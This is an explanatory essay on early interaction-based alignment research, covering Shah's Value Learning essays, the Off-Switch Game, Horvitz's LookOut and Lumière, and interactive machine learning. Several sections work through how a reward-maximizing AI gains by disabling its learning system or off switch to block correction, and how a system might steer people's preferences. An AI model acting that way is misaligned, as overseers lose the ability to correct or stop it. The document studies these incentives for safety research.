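# The precursors of interaction-based AI alignment: mixed-initiative interfaces, interactive machine learning and approval-directed agents

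## The 2018 proposal: steering an AI system by continuing feedback

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that behave as their users intend. One approach is to work out what people value, put that into the system and then let it act. Interaction-based approaches leave the specification unfinished, and people keep the system on course by giving it feedback while it runs. Rohin Shah argued for continuing feedback in *Value Learning*, a series of essays on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for researchers in the field. *Alignment Newsletter #31* (Shah, 2018) reported the forum's official launch in early November. The Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, a podcast interview from the same period, introduces Shah as a fifth-year PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, with the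 Center for Human-Compatible AI.

The series began with a preface on 30 October 2018 and a first essay on 1 November. Shah planned the opening part mainly as a collection of existing writing joined by a narrative, and several of the essays are by other people, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Shah's case for continuing interaction is called the 2018 proposal here because the series began that year, though its central text, the essay on feedback titled "Human-AI Interaction", came out on 15 January 2019. The conclusion followed on 3 February 2019.

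### Policies, rewards and values

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it may meet. A reward function gives a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, with higher numbers for better results. In reinforcement learning a program tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy so that the total it can expect goes up. The formal version in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, an essay on training by human feedback, has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the starting state and for the state that follows each action, a time horizon *T* and a reward function *R*. The agent looks for the policy that makes the following sum as large as possible:

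E[ *R*(s₀, a₀) + *R*(s₁, a₁) + … + *R*(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s₀ and a₀ are the state and action at the start, s₁ and a₁ are those one step later, and E is the average over all random outcomes. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from behavior, usually a person's, and infers a reward function that would explain it.

Jan Leike and colleagues point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that games suit reinforcement learning because they come with a score. Most of what people want from a machine has no score, and a hand-written one tends to contain small errors that a strong optimizer exposes. For example, a designer might reward points in a boat-racing game where the boat that collects the most points on the training course also wins the race. On another course, the boat may collect more points by never finishing.

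This is why researchers want to learn from data what people care about. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) defines ambitious value learning as the attempt to infer from human behavior an explicit utility function that an AI system could then maximize in any situation. A utility function here is roughly a reward function that can depend on the whole history. If this worked, the system could do better by people than they would do for themselves. Shah sets practical obstacles aside at this stage, allowing unlimited computing power and even data from people in simulated worlds with false memories of their lives.

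The project looks doubtful even on those terms. People make mistakes, so inferring their values from behavior requires a model of those mistakes, and Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone cannot supply one. The same behavior could come from someone pursuing a reward *R* with perfect competence or its opposite, −*R*, with perfect incompetence. Both explanations fit every observation, and a preference for simplicity does not identify the right one. Assumptions about human rationality must therefore come from a source other than behavior, and Shah expected any such assumption to be somewhat wrong. It is also unclear whether a true human utility function exists. In the discussion under the essay, a reader objected that a person with different life experiences would end up with different values,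 so the simulated worlds would not yield one consistent answer. Shah replied that anyone who takes this view has a very good reason to think that the search for the true human utility function cannot succeed.

Narrow value learning, according to Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* (2019), aims for behavior that people want within some domain, without expecting it to carry over to new circumstances. The simplest method is imitation, which limits the system to the level of its supervisor. A system that learns from people's preferences between behaviors can exceed that level, because supervisors can often recognize a good performance that they could not give themselves. A domain can be as narrow as someone's taste in food or as broad as their life goals, which a system might work out and help with for decades. Christiano used the term a little differently, for learning people's subgoals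 and instrumental values (things they want as a means to something else), but Shah thought that the two definitions referred to the same thing.

Shah's interest in interaction grew out of a worry about goals. A goal-directed agent picks its actions by how well their consequences serve a goal. Such an agent can reach almost any long-term goal more easily if it stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps its goal from changing. Researchers call these intermediate aims convergent instrumental subgoals. They would give a powerful agent reason to resist anyone who tried to correct its goal, which is why even a small error in that goal could do so much harm.

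In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah recalled entering the field believing that the whole problem was to find the right utility function. He later realized that this assumed a superintelligent system must be maximizing something over the long term. He argued that no theorem proves this. Programs can select actions without searching through the consequences and scoring them. Shah thought goal-directed systems were the likely default because they are economically efficient. He admitted that he did not know how to build the alternatives, and claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule them out.

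### The car from San Francisco to Los Angeles

The interaction essay opens with the example of programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors to gather information on the way. Computing the whole sequence of controls before departure would require predicting the weather, the movements of all the other cars, the friction along every stretch of road and the exact effect of each turn of the wheel. Some prediction will be off, and the errors will compound. With sensors, the car can detect that it has drifted and steer back. It is much easier to build a controller that keeps a car pointed roughly the right way than to make a plan that gets it there with no adaptation.

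A toy calculation gives an idea of how much easier. Suppose that wind and uneven road push the car sideways by at most one centimeter in each meter of travel. Without sensors the pushes can add up, and after 600 kilometers the car may be six kilometers off to one side. Now let the car measure its offset once per meter and steer back half of it. If *x* is the current offset, the next one is at most

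½*x* + 1 cm

so a car that starts in the middle of its lane never strays more than two centimeters from it, however long the road. The controller has no forecast of the wind. All it needs is a reading of the present error and a limit on how hard the wind can blow.

Shah relies on general results of this kind from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies such systems. Engineers can build feedback controllers, especially for motion tasks, that are guaranteed to reach the goal safely even if an adversary chooses the disturbances, as long as the disturbances are bounded. Without feedback, such a guarantee is impossible in most environments, because any plan fixed in advance can typically be defeated by some disturbance.

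In this analogy, ambitious value learning is the car without sensors. A utility function learned once and then maximized would have to specify the right behavior in every future environment, including ones no human has ever considered. The wind corresponds to new technologies and the changes they cause in what people want. The sensor reading corresponds to human data, which is anything people do or say that informs the system about what they want from it now.

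Shah argued that feedback is necessary when a system acts on its own over a long period (he told one commenter to think of centuries) and has done only narrow value learning. People's instrumental values will change over such a period, so something has to keep the system on track. The argument has little force for a short task in a stable setting, and anyone who believes ambitious value learning can succeed could reject it. The theorems of control theory also do not automatically apply, because they assume a working sensor and a known target, and human feedback may be a poor substitute for either.

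Shah adds that the feedback need not come through an explicit mechanism. An AI system does not have to consult a person every few time steps, and it may seek feedback because doing so is an effective way to help someone. But he does require any alignment proposal to have some way of taking in information about what people want in radically different circumstances. He applies this even to proposals with no live human in them, such as some researchers' suggestion to define right behavior as whatever idealized or simulated people would decide after long reflection. Shah says it is important that the simulated people have experiences similar to those of real people, because otherwise their verdicts make poor feedback.

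### A reward estimate that people keep correcting

An explicit mechanism is still one good way to ensure feedback. A system with such a mechanism would constantly use narrow value learning to find out what to do. In the simplest design, the system estimates the reward function and picks the action that does best under that estimate. People respond, the learning method uses their response to update the estimate, and the system chooses again.

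Shah himself raises the most serious problem with this design. The system chooses actions that maximize future reward by its current estimate, but a later correction will lead it to do things that this estimate scores badly. Suppose that a robot tidies an office and its current estimate gives 10 points for every hour of clearing desks. In an hour, its owner will explain that the papers on the desks should stay where they are. The robot will then change its behavior and earn only 2 points an hour by the old estimate. Over a ten-hour day, a plan that allows the correction scores 10 + 9 × 2 = 28. A plan that first blocks the correction by disabling the learning system loses 1 point for doing so and scores 99. A robot that maximizes its current estimate would therefore choose the second plan, even if it had no dislike of its owner.

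Shah describes the same fault as inconsistency over time. At any point, the system has reason to treat the expected change in the reward as an obstacle and undo it if it can. So a design with built-in feedback can look, at each moment, like an agent with a fixed long-term goal, the type that worried him most.

Shah replied in part that the goals in this loop come from the person, and that any approach with that property requires some interaction. He hoped that the human and AI system together would be goal-directed, and therefore economically useful, but that the AI system would not be goal-directed on its own. The pair would then pursue the human's instrumental subgoals. One commenter was unconvinced, noting that people consider the preferences of children and pets but don't simply obey them. Another answered that in those cases the goals come mostly from the cleverer party, which is the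 arrangement Shah wanted to avoid. That seems right as a reading of Shah, though it leaves open how to build such a pair.

The next essay in the series, published on 19 January 2019, gave a more technical reply. If the reward is going to change, a sensible way of choosing actions should account for that beforehand. Shah therefore considers a system with a probability distribution over possible reward functions instead of a single estimate. *Value Learning*, a LessWrong forum topic page that shares the series' name, credits Daniel Dewey with proposing in 2011 that an agent have a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability. Human feedback is then evidence about which function is the true one. Switching off the source of that evidence makes it harder to earn the true reward, so the incentive from the office example reverses.

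The same reasoning applies to switching a machine off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this in 2017 with the Off-Switch Game, in which a machine can act at once, shut itself down, or let a person decide between the two. The action has a value *U* to the person, which the machine does not know. Acting is worth E[*U*] and shutting down is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, leaving the choice to the person is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than either alternative. For example, if the machine assigns a probability of 60% to *U* = 10 and 40% to *U* = −10, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person stops the action whenever it is bad.

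But if the person in this example makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the machine does better by acting without asking once *e* exceeds 0.4. Learning more also weakens the case for deferring. A machine that is certain *U* is positive gains nothing by deferring, so any chance of human error makes acting the better choice. Shah pointed out that the model leaves out most of what a real system could do. Such a system could first disable its off switch, keep collecting information about the reward until it had nothing left to learn, and then optimize the reward it had learned.

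The disabled switch does no harm if the pool of reward functions includes the true one with enough weight and everything else works, because the machine's estimate of what people want ends up more accurate than their own. If the pool leaves out the true function, which Shah thought likely, the machine settles on a wrong one and nobody can stop it. Corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept and assist correction by the people responsible for it, is meant to protect against such mistakes. Shah concluded that reward uncertainty is not sufficient to secure corrigibility.

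Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two more reasons why an AI agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. Both reasons challenge assumptions in the calculation above. The calculation assumes that the agent maximizes expected value, in which case free information never lowers the expected result. An agent with another decision rule, such as a strongly risk-averse one, may turn free information down. The calculation also assumes that the person's choice reveals whether the action was good.

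Some readers of the interaction essay looked for simpler fixes. One suggested that a system that learns how much people approve of actions could also learn that they disapprove of tampering with the learning system, and that this disapproval outweighs any gain from tampering. Shah had not thought of this and called it promising. The suggestion resembles Christiano's earlier proposal for approval-directed agents, which choose actions by predicted human approval.

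### The limits of the people who give feedback

So far, this section has assumed that the person knows what feedback to give. But as AI systems become more powerful, they may need feedback on situations too complicated for people to understand, and people then can't give useful feedback. Shah was optimistic about this problem for two reasons. He reasoned that if the remaining questions are too difficult for people to answer, people have probably already settled all the simple parts of the reward, and so have probably averted the risk of human extinction. He also thought that if the answers do matter, people will have better tools for finding them. He mentioned technologies that would expand human abilities, such as brain enhancement, but AI systems that do some of the thinking for the person giving feedback are a nearer prospect.

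He names recursive reward modeling, from the research agenda of Leike and colleagues, as the method for this. In ordinary reward modeling, a system learns a reward function from interaction with the user, then optimizes that function through reinforcement learning. The recursive version uses agents trained this way to help the user evaluate the next, more capable agent. A person who cannot judge a long technical report unaided might be able to do so with one assistant that checks the calculations and another that summarizes the sources.

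The appeal to tools is the stronger of these two grounds. The other assumes that hard questions will arise only after the important ones are settled, and there is no general reason to expect that order. For example, whether a very large program contains a deliberate flaw is a hard question even for someone whose wishes about the program are simple. Assistance addresses such cases, but a judge who relies on assistants then depends on their having learned from sound feedback too.

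The last problem in the essay concerns the analogy itself. A driver knows that the destination is Los Angeles, and control theory takes the path as given, but in alignment, Shah concedes, even the human does not know the goal. People learn what they want as they go along, so they cannot always give adequate feedback, and someone must also look after the process by which they learn. A system might steer that process, for example by persuading people to want whatever is easy to provide, and it would then detect no error. Shah treats worries about manipulation as part of this problem and offers no remedy in the essay. He acknowledges that the model with uncertain rewards does not help either, because it assumes a person who knows the true reward and can give useful feedback about it.

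Wei Dai, a regular critic in these discussions, had pressed the point a little earlier, in the comments on the essay about goal-directed behavior. Dai argued that approaches that keep a human in the loop inherit human failings, because people's values drift, people can be corrupted and manipulated, and they cooperate badly. A goal-directed agent with a well-chosen goal might avoid much of this. Shah answered that the goal has to come from humans, so it should carry the same failings. Dai replied that the goal could refer to idealized humans. Shah asked whether real people couldn't defer to idealized ones if they thought that was better, and Dai replied that real people might be corrupted before they had the chance. Shah called this a good point and granted that it was not clear whether an AI system without goals of its own could offer similar protection. He remained more optimistic than Dai,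 largely because he expected an informal solution to be good enough.

Other people had worked on parts of this arrangement before the series began, often for much simpler machines. Designers of mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the user or the software may take the next step, had to decide when a program should act, ask or wait. In interactive machine learning, a person sees the result of each small update and deliberately gives the next correction. Other researchers trained agents by human reward, the praise or blame a person gives an agent while watching it act. In 2014, Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent, which takes the action it predicts its overseer would rate highest after consideration. By 2018, agents were also learning from people's comparisons between two pieces of behavior.

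## Act, ask or wait: mixed-initiative interfaces

Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, debated how much software should do on its own initiative. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects by pointing, see the effect at once and can reverse it. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued for software agents, programs that learn a person's habits and interests and act on that person's behalf. They debated on stage at two conferences in early 1997, and a magazine for interface designers printed excerpts.

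Shneiderman's examples were displays that let people find things for themselves. One showed 1,500 films as points on a chart that updated within a tenth of a second when users filtered the films with sliders. Another plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders and revealed odd lines of points. The researchers suspected a bug until they clicked on the points and found that police had brought in all these people on the same day in drug raids. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such a pattern. His larger concern was that people should be able to predict what a system would do, so that they would be willing to take responsibility for the result. In cockpits and nuclear control rooms, he said, operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do switch it off, even when it could have helped them.

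Maes expected people with too much to do to hand some of it to computers, as they already did to human assistants. Her group had built a marketplace in which an agent sold second-hand goods for its user. The user might tell it to ask $12 for a CD, to go no lower than $9 and to hold out for most of two months. Maes didn't mind giving up control over the details of a sale, just as she didn't mind leaving the details of a repair to a car mechanic, as long as people could take control back when they wanted. She also kept to tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as recommending a web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right.

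Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the debate format suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation, since people would still need a good interface for everything the agent did not do. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" and accepted adaptive methods that work behind a predictable interface, as engine control does in a car. Neither offered a rule for when an agent should step in.

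Marti Hearst's introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, defines mixed-initiative interaction as a flexible strategy in which the person and the computer each contribute what they do best, at the most suitable time. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, is the fullest early treatment. It sets out 12 principles and illustrates them with LookOut, a prototype that added automatic scheduling to Outlook, Microsoft's mail and calendar program.

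### How LookOut handles an email

Suppose a user opens a message proposing lunch next Tuesday. Without LookOut, the user has to open the calendar, find the day, enter the time and type a subject. LookOut can do all of this, but it first has to estimate whether the user wants it to.

LookOut uses a text classifier, a program that sorts messages by their wording, to estimate the probability that the user will want to look at the calendar or schedule something. Horvitz's team trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar and half not. LookOut compares the probability for each new message with two thresholds. It does nothing if the probability is below the lower threshold, asks the user if it is between the two, and acts without asking if it is above the upper one.

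Going ahead starts a second stage of analysis, in which LookOut searches the message for a date and time. It counts dates from the day the sender wrote the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's message means today. It can also interpret phrases such as "later in the week" or "grab lunch". It then opens the calendar and fills in a draft appointment, which the user can edit and save.

LookOut can ask through an ordinary dialog box or through an animated character that speaks and listens. The user can answer "sure" or "go away". If no answer comes, the character makes an apologetic gesture and disappears. It stays longer if the probability is high or if the microphone picks up a "hmmm".

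### Where the two thresholds come from

The thresholds follow from what each outcome is worth to the user. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the service, given the message. Horvitz assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. The expected utilities (EU) of the three options are

EU(act) = *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

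EU(wait) = *p* × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(wait, unwanted)

EU(ask) = *p* × u(ask, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(ask, unwanted)

Each of these is a straight line when plotted against *p*, and the best option is whichever line is highest. The program should switch from waiting to asking where those two lines cross. Setting EU(wait) equal to EU(ask) and solving for *p* gives

*p*₁ = *L* / (*L* + *B*)

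Here *L* is the loss from asking instead of waiting when the user does not want the service, u(wait, unwanted) − u(ask, unwanted), and *B* is the benefit of asking when the user does, u(ask, wanted) − u(wait, wanted). The upper threshold, *p*₂, has the same form, but *L* is now the loss from acting instead of asking when the user does not want the service, u(ask, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted), and *B* is the benefit of acting without asking when the user does, u(act, wanted) − u(ask, wanted).

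Horvitz gives no numbers, so take these as an example:

| | Service wanted | Service unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The lower threshold is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29, and the upper one is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The program waits below 0.29, asks between 0.29 and 0.75, and acts above 0.75. At *p* = 0.5, asking is worth 0.7, against 0.55 for waiting and 0.5 for acting. If the program could not ask, it would switch from waiting to acting at 0.53.

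If both numbers for asking were 0.2 lower, asking would never be the best choice. This could easily happen, since people tire of constant questions.

Horvitz's thresholds depend on the user's situation. When someone is concentrating on another task, an unwanted calendar window does more harm. If its utility falls from 0 to −0.6 and that of an unwanted question from 0.6 to 0.4, the program waits up to a probability of 0.44 and acts only above 0.83. (The negative number is outside the zero-to-one scale, but rescaling all six numbers would not change the thresholds.) When the user is in a hurry for the appointment, the lower threshold falls, because failing to help does more harm. If the utility of waiting when the user wants the service drops from 0.3 to 0.1, with everything else as in the table, the program starts asking at 0.22.

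Some busy people find questions a nuisance but don't mind the action itself so much. For them, lowering only the value of an unwanted question, from 0.6 to 0.4, reduces the upper threshold to 0.67. At *p* = 0.7, the program would have asked before, but now it acts without asking. Giving more weight to the burden of interruptions can therefore lead to more autonomous action as well as more silence.

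All of this requires an accurate *p*. Half the messages in LookOut's initial training set were relevant, but few inboxes have that proportion. Suppose the classifier gives a message a probability of 0.75 on the assumption that half of all messages are relevant. If only one in ten is, the same evidence supports a probability of 0.25, and the best choice changes from acting to waiting. Horvitz does not discuss this problem, but users could correct for it by entering their own utilities or setting LookOut's two thresholds directly.

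Researchers now apply the same reasoning to agents built on language models. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) criticize fixed confidence thresholds because they need tuning for each task and don't account for the stakes. Their agents weigh the expected gain from asking a question against the effort it requires of the user.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, cite Horvitz's work and extend the problem to several agents that share one person. For example, one coding agent may need to know which time zone defines a business day, while another needs to know whether customers can combine two discounts. Each agent can ask, search old records for the answer, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with other work may be better off asking early, since it loses no time while it waits. A single probability was enough for LookOut because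 it handled one message for one user, but with several agents, the best question to answer first depends on all the waiting questions, so no ranking that scores each agent separately is optimal. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules.

### Keeping wrong guesses cheap

Several of Horvitz's principles assume that the program will often guess wrong. One is that users should be able to start or stop the service easily. In LookOut, they could start it by clicking an icon, and turn down an offer with a word or by closing the message. Another is to minimize the harm from poor guesses. LookOut's questions went away by themselves, and the appointments it made were drafts. Even when it guessed wrong, the user usually ended up near the right page of the calendar.

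A third principle is to do less when unsure, but to do it correctly. If LookOut could not find a definite day and time in a message, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. The program can therefore do part of a task instead of all or none of it. That part can still be useful, and the user does not have to undo it.

Horvitz also wanted such systems to keep learning by observation. If a user opened the calendar within a set time after reading a message, LookOut stored the message as a relevant example, and it retrained its classifier on a schedule the user could set. Microsoft's page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* calls this "streaming supervision". In the terms of Shah's essays, it is narrow value learning. The program learns the probability that the user wants a known service. It does not learn the utilities, which the designers or the user set, so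 LookOut has no counterpart to the reward estimate that people keep correcting in the 2018 proposal.

Horvitz measured only timing. An offer that arrives while someone is still reading is a distraction, so the team recorded how long "several users" looked at a message before opening the scheduling service themselves. The delay increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flattens out for very short and very long messages. LookOut used a default model based on these studies and could fit a new one to its own user.

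The paper reports no accuracy for the classifier and no trial of LookOut as a whole, so it is unknown whether people scheduled meetings faster with it, whether they liked it, or whether the expected-utility rule did better than a simple one. Shneiderman had ended the 1997 debate with a plea for such evidence, from "real users doing real tasks". The equations show what a program should do if its probabilities and utilities are right, but they cannot show whether a real program meets that condition.

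### Lumière and the Office Assistant

By then Microsoft had released Office 97 with the much better-known Office Assistant, an animated character that appeared by default as a paper clip. The assistant grew partly out of research by Horvitz's group. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes that research, which began in 1993.

They first ran studies in which a hidden person played the part of the software. Volunteers worked on tasks in Excel while an expert in another room watched a copy of their screen and typed advice. The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they were typically unsure. Bad advice distracted users, who took it seriously and began to experiment with the features it mentioned, even when these had nothing to do with their task. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right and gave more advice along the same lines.

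The experts' own mistake produced the feedback that should have corrected them. This is a small example of a problem that Shah later left open, in which a system influences the people whose feedback is supposed to guide it. LookOut would have the same weakness if it learned from a user's exploration of a calendar that it had opened unasked. In the Lumière studies, the experts eventually adapted by offering advice less readily, wording it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x") and breaking it into small steps.

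The Lumière prototype for Excel calculated a probability for each of about 40 problems a user might have, and a separate probability that the user wanted help at that moment. For example, someone who searched through several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and then paused probably needed assistance. A small window offered help only if the probability that the user wanted it exceeded a threshold the user had set. *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz's web page about the research, describes the threshold setting as a "volume control" with a slider between "bother me less" and "bother me more". If the user ignored the window, it disappeared with a short apology.

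The product Microsoft released handled far more possible goals, up to thousands in each program, but its reasoning was shallower. According to Horvitz and colleagues, it kept no lasting profile of the user, considered only the most recent actions and left out the calculation of when to offer help. The probabilistic part worked only when the user asked for assistance. The Office team used a fairly simple set of rules for unprompted tips, and Horvitz recalls that the researchers worried this would distract people. Fortune (2016) reports that users almost universally reviled the paper clip and that Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001.

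Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, tells the story differently in Hardcore Software's "042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown". The team put the Assistant through its most intensive usability testing to date, and many participants were pleased. Sinofsky says the researchers' approach was inadequate because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any given time. He was hurt when the researcher behind the probabilistic technology later told *The Economist* that Microsoft had not used enough of it. In his view, the real mistake was a single tip that appeared whenever someone typed "Dear" and a name and pressed return. The Assistant displayed a message that the user seemed to be writing a letter, and anyone who accepted its help got a complicated series of options, most of which went unused.

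The letter tip usually identified the task correctly but misjudged whether the user wanted help, a confusion that Horvitz's equations would have exposed. Someone who types "Dear Anna" is very probably writing a letter, but *p* has to be the probability that this person wants help with it, which may be close to zero. Accepting the offer was also burdensome, contrary to the principle that errors should cause little trouble.

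Still, the sources support only part of the charge that Microsoft abandoned good principles. Horvitz published the 12 principles two years after Office 97, so the company left out the prototype's method for deciding when to interrupt, not the published list. It kept one safeguard by letting users turn the Assistant off. Neither side reports a test of the released version against the one the researchers wanted, and Sinofsky's point about the number of commands applies to both versions.

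### The same choice with an off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot similarly chooses between acting, switching itself off and waiting for a person's decision. The robot has an incentive to wait because it is uncertain about the reward, and this incentive weakens as it becomes more certain.

In the earlier example, the action was worth either 10 or −10 to a person who always decides correctly, and a robot that estimated a 60% chance of the good outcome gained 4 by deferring to that person. If the probability of the good outcome is *p*, waiting is worth 10*p* and acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10, so waiting is better by 10 × (1 − *p*). This advantage falls to 1 when *p* is 0.9 and to 0.1 when *p* is 0.99.

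This calculation includes no penalty for interrupting the person. If each question subtracts 1 from the payoff, waiting is worth 10*p* − 1. The robot then switches off below *p* = 0.1, asks between 0.1 and 0.9, and acts above 0.9, which is the same two-threshold pattern as in LookOut. Even a small penalty has this effect, because it outweighs the benefit of asking when the robot is nearly certain. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results of the original game require feedback to carry no penalty.

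Human error has a similar effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. They describe the robot's belief about the action's value *U* by a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the robot's next best option, and it comes to

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

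The function π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, and its slope π′ measures how strongly the person's decisions respond to that value. *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the information in the person's decision. The second is what it would lose if the person overruled it for reasons unrelated to the action's value.

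As σ shrinks toward zero, the first term vanishes, but the second remains as long as the person sometimes overrules the robot by mistake. In one setting of the model, the person stops an action worth 1 about 27% of the time. A robot certain that the action is worth 1 expects to lose 0.27 by waiting, so it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality.

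An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers cannot solve this by making it as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Additional doubt made it defer more but achieve less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. LookOut has the same trade-off on a smaller scale, because a program that asks about every message saves its user very little work.

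A machine also has a reason not to defer when it has information that the person lacks. In an example by Garber and colleagues, a person wants to delete some files and knows which of two operating systems the computer runs. An AI assistant doesn't know this, but it can tell whether the deletion program suits the old system or the new one. All four combinations of system and program are equally likely. On the old system, the matching program is worth 3, and the wrong one is worth −5 because it crashes the computer. On the new system, the matching program is worth 5, and the wrong one is worth −1 because it merely fails.

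If the assistant always waits for permission, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which yields an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the old-system program without asking and waits only with the other one. The person here is perfectly rational, so the assistant's only reason not to defer is its private knowledge. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. LookOut's users faced little of this problem, because they could read the email themselves.

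The models differ most in who can stop the machine. When LookOut goes ahead without asking, the user can still close the calendar, discard the draft or return to manual operation. The probability *p* determines only whether the program acts first, and no value of *p* disables those controls. In the off-switch game, acting without waiting means bypassing human oversight, for example by disabling the switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) goes further and counts every decision not to defer as disabling the switch. Because the robot moves first, the person can stop it only if the robot calculates that leaving the switch alone is better. An overconfident estimate gives a LookOut user an unwanted calendar window, but in the game it would take away the person's ability to intervene. Horvitz could treat easy termination as an interface design problem because LookOut had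 no way to interfere with it.

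## Train, look, correct: interactive machine learning

LookOut learned by watching what its user did with the calendar. In interactive machine learning, people teach a program on purpose and soon see what each lesson has changed. *Power to the People* (2014), a survey of the field by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, contrasts this with a project in which machine-learning specialists helped biochemists sort proteins into groups. The specialists would produce a grouping, and the biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small. The specialists would then adjust the settings and bring a new grouping to the next meeting. The process was so slow that the specialists eventually wrote algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

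Amershi and colleagues define interactive machine learning by how the model updates. The updates are rapid, meaning the model responds immediately to the user's input; focused, meaning only a particular aspect of the model changes; and incremental, meaning no single update changes the model drastically. People can then connect a change in the output to what they just did, and steer the model by trial and error without knowing how the algorithm works.

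### Human-in-the-loop, active and interactive learning

"Human-in-the-loop" is a much broader label than "interactive machine learning". It covers any system whose operation or training includes a person's input, whether or not the system learns from it. For example, a bank clerk who must approve each loan a program recommends is in the loop even if the program never learns from the clerk's decisions.

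In active learning, the program chooses which examples to ask a person about. A company that sends the chosen examples to paid annotators and retrains its model a week later is using active learning, but not interactive machine learning. A person who picks the examples and watches the model change after each one is doing interactive machine learning without active learning. A robot that asks its teacher a question after every lesson combines the two.

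Amershi and colleagues also limit their survey to people who are consciously trying to improve the learner. This excludes websites that adapt to visitors' clicks without the visitors' knowledge, and it would also exclude LookOut's learning by observation. Knox, in the MIT course slides *Interactive Machine Learning*, similarly requires that the person provide input intentionally, as a teacher. Shah's notion of human data is wider, so the user studies in this field bear only on the part of the 2018 proposal where people know they are giving feedback.

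### Painting a classifier with Crayons

The survey credits Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen, of Brigham Young University, with introducing the term "interactive machine learning" to human-computer interaction research in 2003. Ware, Frank and colleagues had already used it in *Interactive machine learning* (2001) for a slightly different process, in which users built classifiers in a two-dimensional visual display without help from a learning algorithm. Even people who were not experts in the subject could often compete with the best algorithms when a few attributes were enough for good predictions. The algorithms did better when the answer depended on many attributes in combination.

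Fails and Olsen kept the algorithm and had people correct it. *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (2003) describes their tool, Crayons, for designers who want a computer to respond to what a camera sees, such as a moving hand or the spot of a laser pointer. To respond to a hand, the program must first identify which pixels belong to it. People can easily see where the hand is, but in Fails and Olsen's experience, adjusting a manually coded classifier until it worked could take weeks or months.

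With Crayons, the designer loads some sample pictures and creates a "crayon" for each class, such as skin and background. The designer paints a few strokes with each, and Crayons trains a classifier on the painted pixels and displays its prediction for every pixel as a transparent layer over the picture. In one example, the first classifier labels much of the hand as background. The designer paints more skin where the classifier missed it, and the next version gets most of the hand right but also labels some of the background as skin. Another round of painting corrects that. The designer then moves on to the next picture, and exports the classifier when it is good enough. Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), a companion paper, presents this as a general model in which users train a classifier, view its output and correct it.

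The method reverses several assumptions of conventional machine learning. Usually, a specialist carefully selects a few features, which are the measurable properties the classifier may use, training data are scarce, and training can take a day. Designers who use Crayons don't know which features are relevant, so the tool supplies about 175 for each pixel, including its color, the colors of its neighbors and totals over squares up to 27 pixels wide. Only three to fifteen of these matter for a typical problem, and the algorithm has to find them. Training data are plentiful, because a 320 by 240 picture has 76,800 pixels and a designer can paint thousands of them with a few strokes. Fails and Olsen wanted a new classifier within one to three seconds, even with 200,000 examples, because a longer wait would break the loop of training, looking and correcting.

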